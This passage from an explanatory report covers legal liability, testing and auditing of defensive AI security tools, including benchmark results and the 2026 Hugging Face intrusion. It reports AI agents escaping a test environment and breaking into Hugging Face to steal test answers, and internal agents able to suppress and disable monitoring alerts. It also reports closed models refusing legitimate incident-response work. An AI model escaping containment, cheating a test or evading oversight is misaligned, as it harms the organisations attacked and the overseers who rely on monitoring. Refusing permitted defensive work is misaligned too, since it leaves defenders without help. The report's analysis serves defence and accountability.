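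The manufacturer also remains responsible for security updates within its control. A vendor that lets its detector drift for two years can't escape liability by showing that the product was safe when sold. The developer of a defective model inside the product can be liable alongside the vendor.

A manufacturer's liability isn't reduced because an outsider contributed to the harm. If a hacker exploits a flaw in an insulin pump and injures a patient, the manufacturer owes the patient full compensation, and it is up to the manufacturer to pursue any claim against the hacker. The patient's own fault can reduce the award, for example if the patient carelessly failed to install an update that would have fixed the flaw. Contract terms can't exclude or limit this liability, so the caps that defeat many American claims would have no effect here.

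The directive also lets a court order a vendor to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the vendor refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

But only individuals can claim, and only for some kinds of loss:

| Loss after a missed attack | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
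| A patient's injury when ransomware disables a monitor | Yes |
| A family's photographs, destroyed by ransomware | Yes, unless the family can restore them at no cost |
| Savings that a thief transfers out of an account | No |
| Personal data that leaks but remains intact | No, though the GDPR may give a claim |
| A company's lost data or sales | No |

Most losses from intrusions and payment fraud fall into the bottom three rows, so the directive will matter most when a cyberattack physically injures someone or destroys personal files.

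In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did or failed to do. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A company harmed by an attack that its defensive AI missed still has to rely on its contract and on national law, which differs between member states.

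### When a crime does not excuse the defender

A stranger's crime can break the causal link between someone's carelessness and the harm, but it usually does not if the careless person had a duty to prevent that crime. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, although the owner had asked him to shut it. A thief came in and stole jewellery. The decorator had to pay for the loss because theft was the risk that locking the door would have guarded against.

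The same reasoning applies to a vendor that agrees to watch for intruders and then ignores one. That reasoning is less helpful to outsiders. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema in Scotland, which damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owner was not liable, because it did not know that vandals had been lighting fires there. A deployer whose own system had just reported an intruder could not argue that it did not know, but an outsider would still have to show that the deployer owed them a duty.

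If the attacker and a careless defender are both liable, a court may have to divide the loss. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, a New York jury assigned 68% of the fault to the Port Authority, which owned the building, and 32% to the terrorists. The authority's security staff had recommended closing the public car park under the towers, where the bombers left their van. New York's highest court threw out the case in 2011 because the authority had governmental immunity. Still, the verdict shows that a jury may assign more fault to a defender who ignored a specific warning than to the attackers.

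The rule for dividing the loss can matter as much as each party's percentage of fault. Suppose a missed attack costs a customer $1 million, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the attacker, who has disappeared, 20% to the deployer and 10% to the vendor.

| Rule | Deployer pays | Vendor pays | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share, with the attacker counted | $200,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
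| Each pays its own share, with the attacker left out | About $667,000 | About $333,000 | Nothing |
| Joint liability | Up to $1 million, then recovers part from the vendor | Up to $1 million, then recovers part from the deployer | Nothing |

American states differ on which rule they use. Tennessee's supreme court held in 1997 that a psychiatrist who negligently failed to prevent a patient's attack could not have the award reduced for the patient's share of the fault. Otherwise, a defender would pay less when the crime it had a duty to prevent was worse. California holds defendants jointly liable for financial losses, but each pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. Under the GDPR, any organisation responsible for the damage must compensate the victim in full and can then recover the others' shares.

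### When an AI developer is the alleged attacker

OpenAI's AI agents that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. Hugging Face could at least identify who was behind the intrusion. Two lawsuits now seek to hold OpenAI responsible, but neither asks for compensation for Hugging Face.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. The suit alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that OpenAI had run its hacking tests without the classifiers meant to stop high-risk cyber activity, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages. It says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely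 without merit".

LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which requires that the defendant acted "knowingly". It argues that the agents knew they lacked permission and that OpenAI's staff either knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). But Reuters reported that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. That delay could help OpenAI show that it lacked knowledge, though it could also make the company's monitoring look careless.

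OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that its agents acted on their own. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred that defence for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault. The section could also apply to a deployer whose AI closes a genuine alert, and the deployer would then have to defend its decision to rely on the system.

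California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the second lawsuit on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he says makes the company a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta also cites OpenAI's report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

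*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. OpenAI told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident. Under *The T. J. Hooper*, pointing to an industry-wide problem is a weak defence to negligence, but it may help OpenAI show that its practices weren't unusual.

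If Hugging Face brought its own claim, OpenAI might argue that weak defences contributed to the loss, but this would probably work only if the court treated the intrusion as an accident. A burglar generally can't reduce what he owes by pointing out that the victim left a window open. It is unsettled whether a court should treat a company as a burglar because its agents behaved like one. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic also regards liability for autonomous AI as an open question.

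### Strict liability or negligence?

Some lawyers would hold AI developers liable regardless of how much care they took. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite. A blasting company must pay for the damage it causes even if it was careful, because no precaution removes the danger completely. Under the same rule for AI, juries would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a fast-moving field, and developers would have a strong financial reason to improve their safeguards. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the rule to risks of physical harm, whereas most cyberattacks cause financial loss or data theft.

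Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the better main rule, partly because developers don't collect all the benefits of their work. Suppose a model saves its users $100 million, does $30 million of harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent, and earns its developer $20 million. Under strict liability the developer would lose $10 million and might withdraw the model, even though society gains $70 million overall. The argument's weakness is that the people harmed bear the $30 million loss while others benefit.

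Ramakrishnan would also change negligence law to help victims. If a model behaved much as a human criminal would, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The developer's duty would also cover some financial and emotional harm. A victim of an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could then reach a jury by proving what the agents did, and the developer could still win by showing that it took proper care. This seems a reasonable compromise, because the developer has most of the evidence about its own precautions.

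Either kind of liability could discourage developers from looking for dangers, since their findings might later help a claimant. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks lawsuits are not enough, and calls for regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

The comparison with dynamite is much weaker for defensive AI because blasting creates a danger, while a detector that misses an attack usually leaves the customer facing one that already existed. If vendors had to pay for every miss, they would in effect be selling insurance, and a small clinic might no longer be able to afford a detector that stops most attacks.

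## How should a defensive AI system be tested and audited?

An audit should establish which attacks the system can detect, how often it misses them, how many false alarms it raises, and whether anyone acts on the real alerts in time. The deployer needs these answers before an incident, because a miss rate measured in advance helps a court avoid hindsight bias and helps the deployer prove under the GDPR that its security was appropriate. No single law requires every step, so most deployers have to assemble a testing programme from several sources.

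### What the system can see

The auditor can start by listing everything the deployer wants to protect and comparing that list with the machines and accounts that send data to the detector. The two may differ because the deployer has added a server since the last review, or because an employee has switched off a sensor that slowed down a database. The auditor can check coverage reliably by creating a harmless test event on each machine and seeing whether it reaches the detector. At Equifax, a daily test with encrypted traffic would have exposed the expired certificate.

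Gaps in coverage limit the share of attacks a detector can catch. If it catches 95% of attacks on the machines it monitors but monitors only 80% of a company's machines, it catches about 76% of attacks spread evenly across them. It catches fewer if intruders seek out the unmonitored machines.

The auditor also has to check which kinds of activity leave traces that the system reads. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) staged intrusions on ten cloud computers and measured how much of the evidence different tools found. A conventional scanner scored 43.6% on malicious files, processes and network addresses, but only 2.1% on persistence mechanisms, the hidden changes that let an intruder survive a restart or a clean-up. If a deployer used that scanner to decide where its AI looked, the AI would miss nearly all of those changes, however good it was.

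### Measuring misses and false alarms

The auditor has to measure both rates at the threshold the deployer uses every day. False alarms are fairly easy to measure because harmless events are plentiful. The auditor can run the detector on a few weeks of ordinary activity and check a random sample of the alerts.

Misses are harder to measure. A platform can find them by sampling the posts its filter left up, but intrusions are too rare for this to be practical. At the company with a million events a day, a reviewer would have to read about ten million unflagged events to find one miss. The tester therefore has to stage attacks and count how many the detector flags.

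The number of staged attacks determines how much the result proves. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent tests is:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ

If a detector misses none of 300 test attacks, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate on such attacks is below about 1%, because a detector with a 1% miss rate would have about a 5% chance of catching all 300. When a test has no misses, dividing three by the number of attacks approximates this upper limit. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attacks without a miss.

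| Test result | Miss rates compatible with it, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No misses in 30 attacks | Below about 10% |
| No misses in 300 attacks | Below about 1% |
| 2 misses in 100 attacks | About 0.2% to 7% |
| 20 misses in 1,000 attacks | About 1.2% to 3.1% |

A vendor could use either of the last two results to advertise a 2% miss rate. But for a company that faces ten attacks a day, the range from 100 tests corresponds to between about 7 and about 256 misses a year.

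The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the attacks the deployer will face. If the 300 attacks were 10 attacks in 30 nearly identical versions each, the evidence would be closer to that from 10 independent tests, and a detector that missed none could still have a miss rate of up to about 26%. An auditor should therefore report how many distinct kinds of attack the test included and give a separate miss rate for each important kind.

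Repeating a test until the detector passes also makes the result misleading. A detector that misses 5% of attacks has a 36% chance of catching every one in a test of 20. With three attempts, its chance of at least one perfect score rises to about 74%. The auditor should set the pass mark beforehand and ask the vendor for the results of every attempt.

### Flaws that make a detector look better than it is

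Even a large test can mislead if it is badly designed. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten flaws and found at least three of them in every paper.

| Flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The test data don't resemble real activity |
| Label inaccuracy | Some attacks carry the label "harmless", or the reverse |
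| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns an accident of the data instead of signs of an attack |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers choose the threshold using the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | Nobody compares the model with a simpler method |
| Inappropriate performance measures | A figure such as overall accuracy hides the misses |
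| Base-rate fallacy | Researchers ignore how rare attacks are |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tests the system in realistic conditions |
| Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attackers who target the detector itself |

Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and data snooping affected 73%. The team chose the papers as representative examples, not at random, so the percentages may not hold for all security research.

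In one of their experiments, they trained a detector of malicious Android apps on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. It caught 96.4% of the malicious apps, but only 84.6% when both kinds came from Google's store. The detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart, since one of its strongest signs of a harmless app was the address of Google's store. Its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so a buyer who looked at accuracy alone would hardly have noticed that it was missing more malicious apps.

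In another experiment, a detector built from neural networks caught 88.2% of the malicious traffic in a recorded attack on household devices, with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless packets. A simple rule that only counted packets in each ten-second period caught 99.6% at the same false-alarm rate. The recorded attack was so conspicuous that almost any method would have found it, so Arp and his co-authors did not conclude that companies should buy the simple rule. Without trying a simple method first, nobody would have known how easy the attack was to detect.

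Test attacks should also date from after the end of the detector's training data. Otherwise the detector may recognise an attack because it was trained on it. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found that 65% definitely or probably had this problem to some degree. In the paper's experiment, adding 20% of the test data to a model's training data raised its F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, from 0 to 1) by about 0.08 to 0.11.

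Developers of language models often disclose little about their training data, so a deployer may not be able to tell whether that data includes the attacks used in a test. The deployer can test with attacks from its own unpublished incidents or stage new ones.

Testing a system on recorded attacks, even recent ones, overstates how well it protects against real attackers, who can try something else when an attack fails. Arp and colleagues therefore recommend assuming that attackers will look for weaknesses in the specific system. An auditor can approximate this by giving a skilled team some knowledge of the detector and time to try to get past it.

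### What public tests have found

The best-known public tests of security products are the ATT&CK Evaluations run by MITRE, an American nonprofit. MITRE's staff imitate the recorded behaviour of known attacker groups and note which steps each product detects. MITRE does not rank the products or give an overall score, so vendors can advertise whichever figures suit them. After the 2024 round, for example, the security company SentinelOne advertised that it had detected all 80 steps.

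Those 80 tests were steps in a few staged attacks, and a product that recognises one step may detect the next much more easily. They are therefore weaker evidence than 80 independent tests, which would support a miss rate below about 4%. Vendors also volunteer for the evaluations, know in advance which groups MITRE will imitate, and have their own experts on hand. MITRE began testing for false alarms only in 2024. Eleven vendors took part in 2025, but Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks decided not to. The evaluations can help a buyer see what a product can detect, but not how it will perform with the buyer's own settings and staff.

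Other tests examine how well language models do analysts' work. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta and the security firm CrowdStrike, includes 609 multiple-choice questions about records of malware running in a safe environment. A model had to select every correct option and no wrong ones, and models answered 23–34% of the questions correctly. On questions about published threat reports, they scored 43–53% when they read the pages as images, and 5–10 percentage points more when they had the text. These are written exams, so they don't measure a model's miss rate or false-alarm rate on a stream of real alerts.

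*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents under conditions closer to the real job. The researchers staged eight attacks on a fictional company, collected 57 tables of logs, and asked the agents 589 questions that required searching the logs. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer that included useful intermediate findings earned partial credit. Claude Opus 4.5 did best with an average of 0.606, about twice GPT-4o's 0.293. Each question started from an alert caused by an attack, so the test didn't measure how agents handle harmless alerts.

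A later test produced a much higher score, which was partly misleading because the model could earn many of the points without seeing the evidence. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used 31 questions from a public investigation game that the software company Splunk had released years earlier. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points with access to the logs and 50.0% with only the questions. GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% without the logs. Claude Fable 5 earned 88.4% with the logs and 14.6% without them. An auditor can run the same check by withholding the evidence. A model that still does well is probably remembering or guessing.

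The same researchers found that spending more didn't reliably improve investigations. Doubling the budget for one model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%. A deployer therefore can't assume that a larger AI budget will make up for poor test results.

*SecRespond* tested 23 models on ten compromised computers. Only 30–40% of the intruder's actions could trigger an alert, so the models had to search for the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average, scoring 79.0% for finding problems and 65.7% for planning repairs, though these figures exclude one computer on which it refused to work. No model found and fixed every problem on any computer. Most models proposed an obvious first repair, such as deleting a malicious file, but omitted later ones, such as changing stolen passwords.

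An agent can also appear to investigate when it is only repeating the alert. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tests for this with 794 cases based on 129 real incident patterns. It scores agents on the assumption that nothing happened unless they find concrete evidence beyond the alert. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested 11 models on incident analysis and alert triage and concluded that the models were progressing towards automation but still needed better reasoning and reliability. The high miss rates that Tsegai and colleagues found in common triage designs support that conclusion.

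Those results concern missed attacks, whereas *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested for wrongful action by letting four models isolate machines, block internet addresses and reset accounts in 40 simulated incidents each. Every model identified the real threat whenever it acted, but also took at least one wrong action in 45–82.5% of incidents, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 acted in every incident and had the highest error rate, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted in 62.5% and had the lowest. With only 40 incidents per model, the true error rate could plausibly be about 67–93% for GPT-5.2 and 29–62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the two models is probably real.

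GPT-5.2 would have earned an excellent score on a test that measured only whether it identified the threat. Barnes's scoring has the opposite gap because it deducts no points when a model lets an attack continue. A deployer needs to count both errors.

Developers have released stronger models since most of these tests, so the scores are a poor guide to what a deployer can buy now. A deployer can still use the test methods with any model, including the no-logs check and the rule that an agent must find evidence beyond the alert.

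### Following an attack through to the response

A detector that never missed an attack would be useless if nobody answered its alerts, so an audit should also test how people respond to them. In a live exercise, a hired team attacks the deployer's real systems while most of the defenders don't know it is a test. The auditor records when the attack began, when the alert appeared, when someone opened it, and when someone contained the attack.

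Suppose that in an exercise the alert appears after 2 minutes, an analyst opens it after 10, and isolating the machine takes another three hours because the only manager who can approve it is asleep. Letting the night analyst isolate machines would save nearly all of the three hours, while a better detector would save at most 2 minutes. The auditor should run some exercises at night or at weekends, when such delays are most likely.

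The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by their supervisors to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Testers gather intelligence on the attackers most likely to target the firm and imitate their methods in attacks on the live systems that support its critical functions. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and only a small group inside the firm knows about it. Afterwards, the testers and defenders review the attack together. DORA also requires most other financial firms to run yearly tests of the systems that support critical functions.

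One exercise every three years is useful for finding specific breakdowns, such as a wrong phone number or an alert that goes to someone who has left the company. It can't establish a miss rate, because the testers may try only a handful of routes, so the deployer still needs the larger set of staged attacks for that.

Live exercises can disrupt real services, so the two sides need an agreed way to stop. They are also expensive, but a dental practice could run a simple version by triggering a harmless test alert on a Saturday night and seeing whether its monitoring company phones.

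### Checking for drift and after updates

A good test result goes out of date when the system, the business or the attackers change. Replaying the same attacks every month can reveal a change in the system, such as a faulty update or a new exception. The deployer also has to add new attacks, because a detector could keep catching all the old ones while missing newer ones.

The monthly test needs a warning level that allows for chance. Suppose a detector normally misses 2% of attacks and the deployer stages 200 a month, so it should miss about 4. If the deployer investigates whenever there are 10 or more misses, chance alone will cause an investigation in fewer than 1% of months. If the miss rate rises to 6%, misses will reach that level in about three months out of four. With only 20 staged attacks a month, the same change would raise the expected number of misses from 0.4 to 1.2, which is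 hard to distinguish from chance.

A defensive AI system should be tested again each time its model is updated. Evertz and his co-authors tested one hate speech detection method on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The oldest version caught 82.1% of the hateful posts, and the other two caught 41.0% and 61.5%. The version with the lowest catch rate was also the least likely to flag a harmless post, so it applied a stricter standard for hate. But a platform that recorded only that it used "GPT-4" could see its catch rate fall by half without knowing why.

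Even an exact model name may not be enough to identify what was tested. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 91.4% of the points in one run of the Splunk game and 78.8% in a later run. OpenAI had verified the researchers' account between the two runs, and Kassianik and colleagues could not tell whether the verification, the date or a change in OpenAI's systems caused the drop.

Fixing a weakness in an AI model may require retraining it, and retraining can make it worse at ordinary work, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on an expert workshop. After a repair, the deployer should therefore repeat the whole test, including the false-alarm part, and not only the attack that got through.

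### Protecting people who are wrongly flagged

The most detailed American model for such a programme comes from a case about false alarms. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. Over five days the system raised more than 900 alerts for one person in more than 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles, so nearly all of them must have been false. Staff who trusted the alerts followed customers, called the police or searched people, including an 11-year-old girl.

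Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to settle. The order banned the company from using facial recognition for security for five years. Before using any other automated biometric surveillance, and at least once a year afterwards, it had to test the system under conditions close to those in its stores. It also had to check whether errors disproportionately affected people of a particular race, sex or age, and train its staff to expect mistakes. It had to tell people when it added them to a watchlist or took action against them, and investigate their complaints. If it could not control the risks, it had to switch the system off.

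The order binds only Rite Aid and concerns biometrics, but a bank could apply the same steps to a fraud model that blocks payments. Checking groups separately is particularly useful, because an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose a model blocks about 0.5% of honest payments. If recent immigrants make 5% of those payments, the model could be blocking 4% of theirs and only 0.3% of everyone else's.

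Complaints also supply evidence that a laboratory test lacks. When a bank blocks a payment, the customer usually knows whether it was genuine. If the bank records what customers report, it can check its false alarms continuously at little cost.

### Which records to keep

After a missed attack, a court will want to know what the system did at the time. The court can learn most of this from five kinds of record.

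| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Model version and instructions | Which system was running |
| Threshold and exceptions, with dates and names | Who chose the settings, and when |
| Inputs | What the system could have seen |
| Scores and alerts | What it detected |
| Decisions, with times and reasons | Who closed or acted on an alert |

The deployer should keep the test results with these records, because the results show what it knew about the miss rate when it chose the threshold.

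Saving outputs as they appear is more important with language models, because the deployer may be unable to recreate a decision by running the system again. A model can give different answers to the same question, and the developer of a closed model may withdraw the old version before a lawsuit begins. A deployer that uses an open-weight model should also record how much it compressed the model to fit its machines, because compression can change the answers.

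Keeping data only for events that raised an alert destroys the evidence about every missed attack, because a missed attack raises no alert. Many deployers will be tempted to do this to save money, but a better compromise is to keep all inputs for a limited period, perhaps a year, and the settings history for much longer, since it takes up almost no space. The inputs contain personal data, so under the GDPR a European deployer has to justify the period it chooses. Deployers should also store the records where an intruder who takes over the network can't alter them.

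Candid records can help the other side in a lawsuit. In 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on its 2019 data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit. Some companies may react by writing less down, but this is risky, especially under the GDPR, where the deployer has the burden of proof. A poor test result also does less damage if the records show what the company did about it.

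### Who should carry out the audit

The people who built or bought a detector have reasons to want it to pass its tests. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. A junior analyst who reports to the manager responsible for the detector may have the expertise but lack the independence and standing.

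AI examiners can lack independence too. In *SecRespond*, one of the three AI models that marked the reports was Claude Opus 4.7, which also ranked first in the test. Wang and colleagues averaged the three sets of marks to reduce individual bias, but having people mark a sample of the reports would be a stronger check.

An outside audit helps only if the auditor can report failures without risking its own business. The deployer usually pays the auditor, as large platforms do under the Digital Services Act. To make leniency less likely, the auditor can choose the test attacks and keep them secret until the day of the test, report to the board instead of the security team, and agree not to sell the deployer any repairs. DORA lets some firms use their own staff for live exercises, but they must use outside testers at least every third time, and the most significant banks must always do so.

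Vendors may refuse to reveal how their products work. The Federal Reserve accepts that banks may not receive a vendor's code or data, but still advises them to check the product's results and monitor them over time. An auditor can stage attacks and count how many the system misses without seeing its code. Before signing a contract, the deployer should make sure it allows such tests. Small deployers could benefit from shared testing facilities, and most participants in the workshop described by Musser and colleagues wanted governments to provide test beds or make audits possible.

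### Which rules require testing

American banks relied on guidance from 2011, known as SR 11-7, to manage the risks of their models. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance recommends validating a model before its first use, comparing its output with what happened, and monitoring it for deterioration. It also suggests "out-of-time" testing, which uses data from a different period than the training data.

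The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because both are changing quickly. It therefore covers a bank's conventional fraud-scoring model but not a language model that sorts the resulting alerts, even though the language model can wrongly dismiss fraud that the scoring model flagged. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including the excluded kinds.

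NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, also covers language models. It applies NIST's cybersecurity framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The profile is voluntary, so its main legal effect would be as evidence of good practice.

The EU's AI Act requires testing, logging and human oversight for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, but most defensive systems fall outside that class. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but expressly exempts those used to detect financial fraud. It also includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, but according to the Act's introductory text, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components.

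The reasoning is clearer for cybersecurity than for fraud. The infrastructure category is meant for components that directly protect people or physical equipment, such as a system that monitors water pressure, whereas a network detector protects them only indirectly. The introductory text says that fraud-detection systems provided for in EU law should not be high-risk, but barely explains why. Legislators may not have wanted to burden tools that other laws encourage banks to use. The exception's weakness is that wrongly freezing a person's account can harm them as much as refusing them a loan.

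Both exclusions have limits. An electricity company's AI that looks for intruders but also controls equipment is not "solely" for cybersecurity. A bank may bring its fraud detection system back onto the high-risk list if it reuses the fraud scores to decide who gets a loan, and an employer may do the same if its detector also evaluates how staff behave at work. A system outside the high-risk class still has to comply with the GDPR and, at a financial firm, with DORA.

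| Source | Does it cover defensive AI? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Yes, except generative and agentic AI | No |
| DORA | Yes, where it supports a financial firm's critical functions | Yes, in the EU |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Yes | No |
| AI Act's high-risk duties | Mostly no | Yes, for systems on the list |
| Rite Aid order | Only biometric surveillance | Only on Rite Aid |

Outside finance, a European deployer's duty to test its detector comes mainly from general security law. For example, Article 32 of the GDPR lists a process for regularly testing security measures among the safeguards that may be appropriate.

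### What an independent incident review adds

Incident reviewers can compare several organisations that faced the same attack and publish the results for everyone else, whereas an audit covers one organisation and a lawsuit covers one dispute. The United States had a body for this, the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members came from government and private companies.

In 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board reported on a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service, in which the intruders read the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The US State Department noticed first because it had paid for more detailed logs and its staff had written their own detection rule. Many other customers had not bought those logs and could not have run the same check. The board called the intrusion "preventable", criticised Microsoft's security culture, and found that Microsoft still did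 not know how the intruders had obtained the key they used.

A lawsuit by one victim might never have produced that comparison, which helps explain what a careful customer could have seen and why a customer without the logs was in a different position. By then, Microsoft had agreed to give more customers access to such logs at no extra charge.

The board also had serious weaknesses. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some of its members worked for companies with an interest in the findings. In January 2025 the government dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telecoms companies. Australia has since given its own review board the power to demand documents. The Australian board is not allowed to assign blame, which should encourage witnesses to be candid but means victims can't rely on it to establish who was at fault.

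After an attack gets past a defensive AI system, the most useful figure a review board could publish is how many comparable defenders missed the same attack. Courts usually lack this figure when they have to decide whether a miss suggests carelessness. Missing an attack that got past 40 of 50 well-run detectors proves very little about any one deployer, but a deployer has much more to explain if only 2 of the 50 missed it.

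## How do open and closed models differ as tools of defence?

The best closed models are usually more capable than open-weight ones and run on somebody else's hardware, but their developers can block a defender's requests or change the model at any time. A defender that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids both problems but has to operate, secure and update the model itself. Hugging Face had to switch from closed models to an open-weight one in July 2026 while dealing with an intrusion.

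### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. According to its technical report, OpenAI had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat by stealing the test's solutions from its servers.

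Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day:

| Day (2026) | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the test environment and setting up a way to send commands |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Quiet reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's production systems |
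| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on internal systems |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and trying to keep access |

The agents got in by uploading a dataset whose settings made Hugging Face's software reveal files from the computer it was running on, including passwords. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* reports that they had administrator control of several clusters (groups of linked computers) about thirteen hours after first running their own code there. They exploited ordinary mistakes, such as a single credential that gave administrator access to every cluster. Other defences held. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that none of the agents' attempts to change cloud resources succeeded. The only customer content they reached was five datasets connected with the test.

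A language model helped to detect the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses one to sort security signals, and that linking those signals exposed the intrusion. But the response was slower than it should have been, and summaries of Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), give different reasons. Hatagale writes that the system linked the signals correctly but did not rate the alert as urgent or page the staff on call, while noze writes that nothing linked the signals in time. Hatagale's version fits the company's disclosure better. If it is right, the AI detected the attack but the escalation rules failed, much as at Capita.

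Neither summary gives the length of the delay, and the disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, so the alert can't have gone unanswered for much longer than that. At worst, the delay was about as long as Capita's 58 hours. The time of the alert affects how much harm a faster response could have prevented. The agents took full control of some machines at 19:53 UTC on Saturday, so a response within an hour could have prevented this if the alert came that morning, but not if it came on Sunday night.

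### What the open-weight model did

Once the team had the attack records, it needed to know what the agents had touched. Reading 17,600 actions at five minutes each would take one analyst more than 180 working days. Hugging Face first tried closed models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reports that they refused a large part of the work. The requests had to include real attack commands, and Hugging Face says the guardrails couldn't distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker".

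The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. Hugging Face says its AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The agents had scrambled much of their traffic but left the key in their own logs, and GLM 5.2 used it to decode the messages, which revealed four times as many stolen secrets as a simple search of the logs had found. That mattered because an intruder can use a stolen password to get back in if nobody knows it was taken.

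Some accounts gave GLM-5.2 too much credit. A headline on Udinmwen's *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (2026) credited it with stopping the attack, but EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* reports that it helped with the review after Hugging Face's staff had contained the intrusion. The disclosure doesn't name the model that did the original triage, so the incident can't show whether open or closed models detect attacks better.

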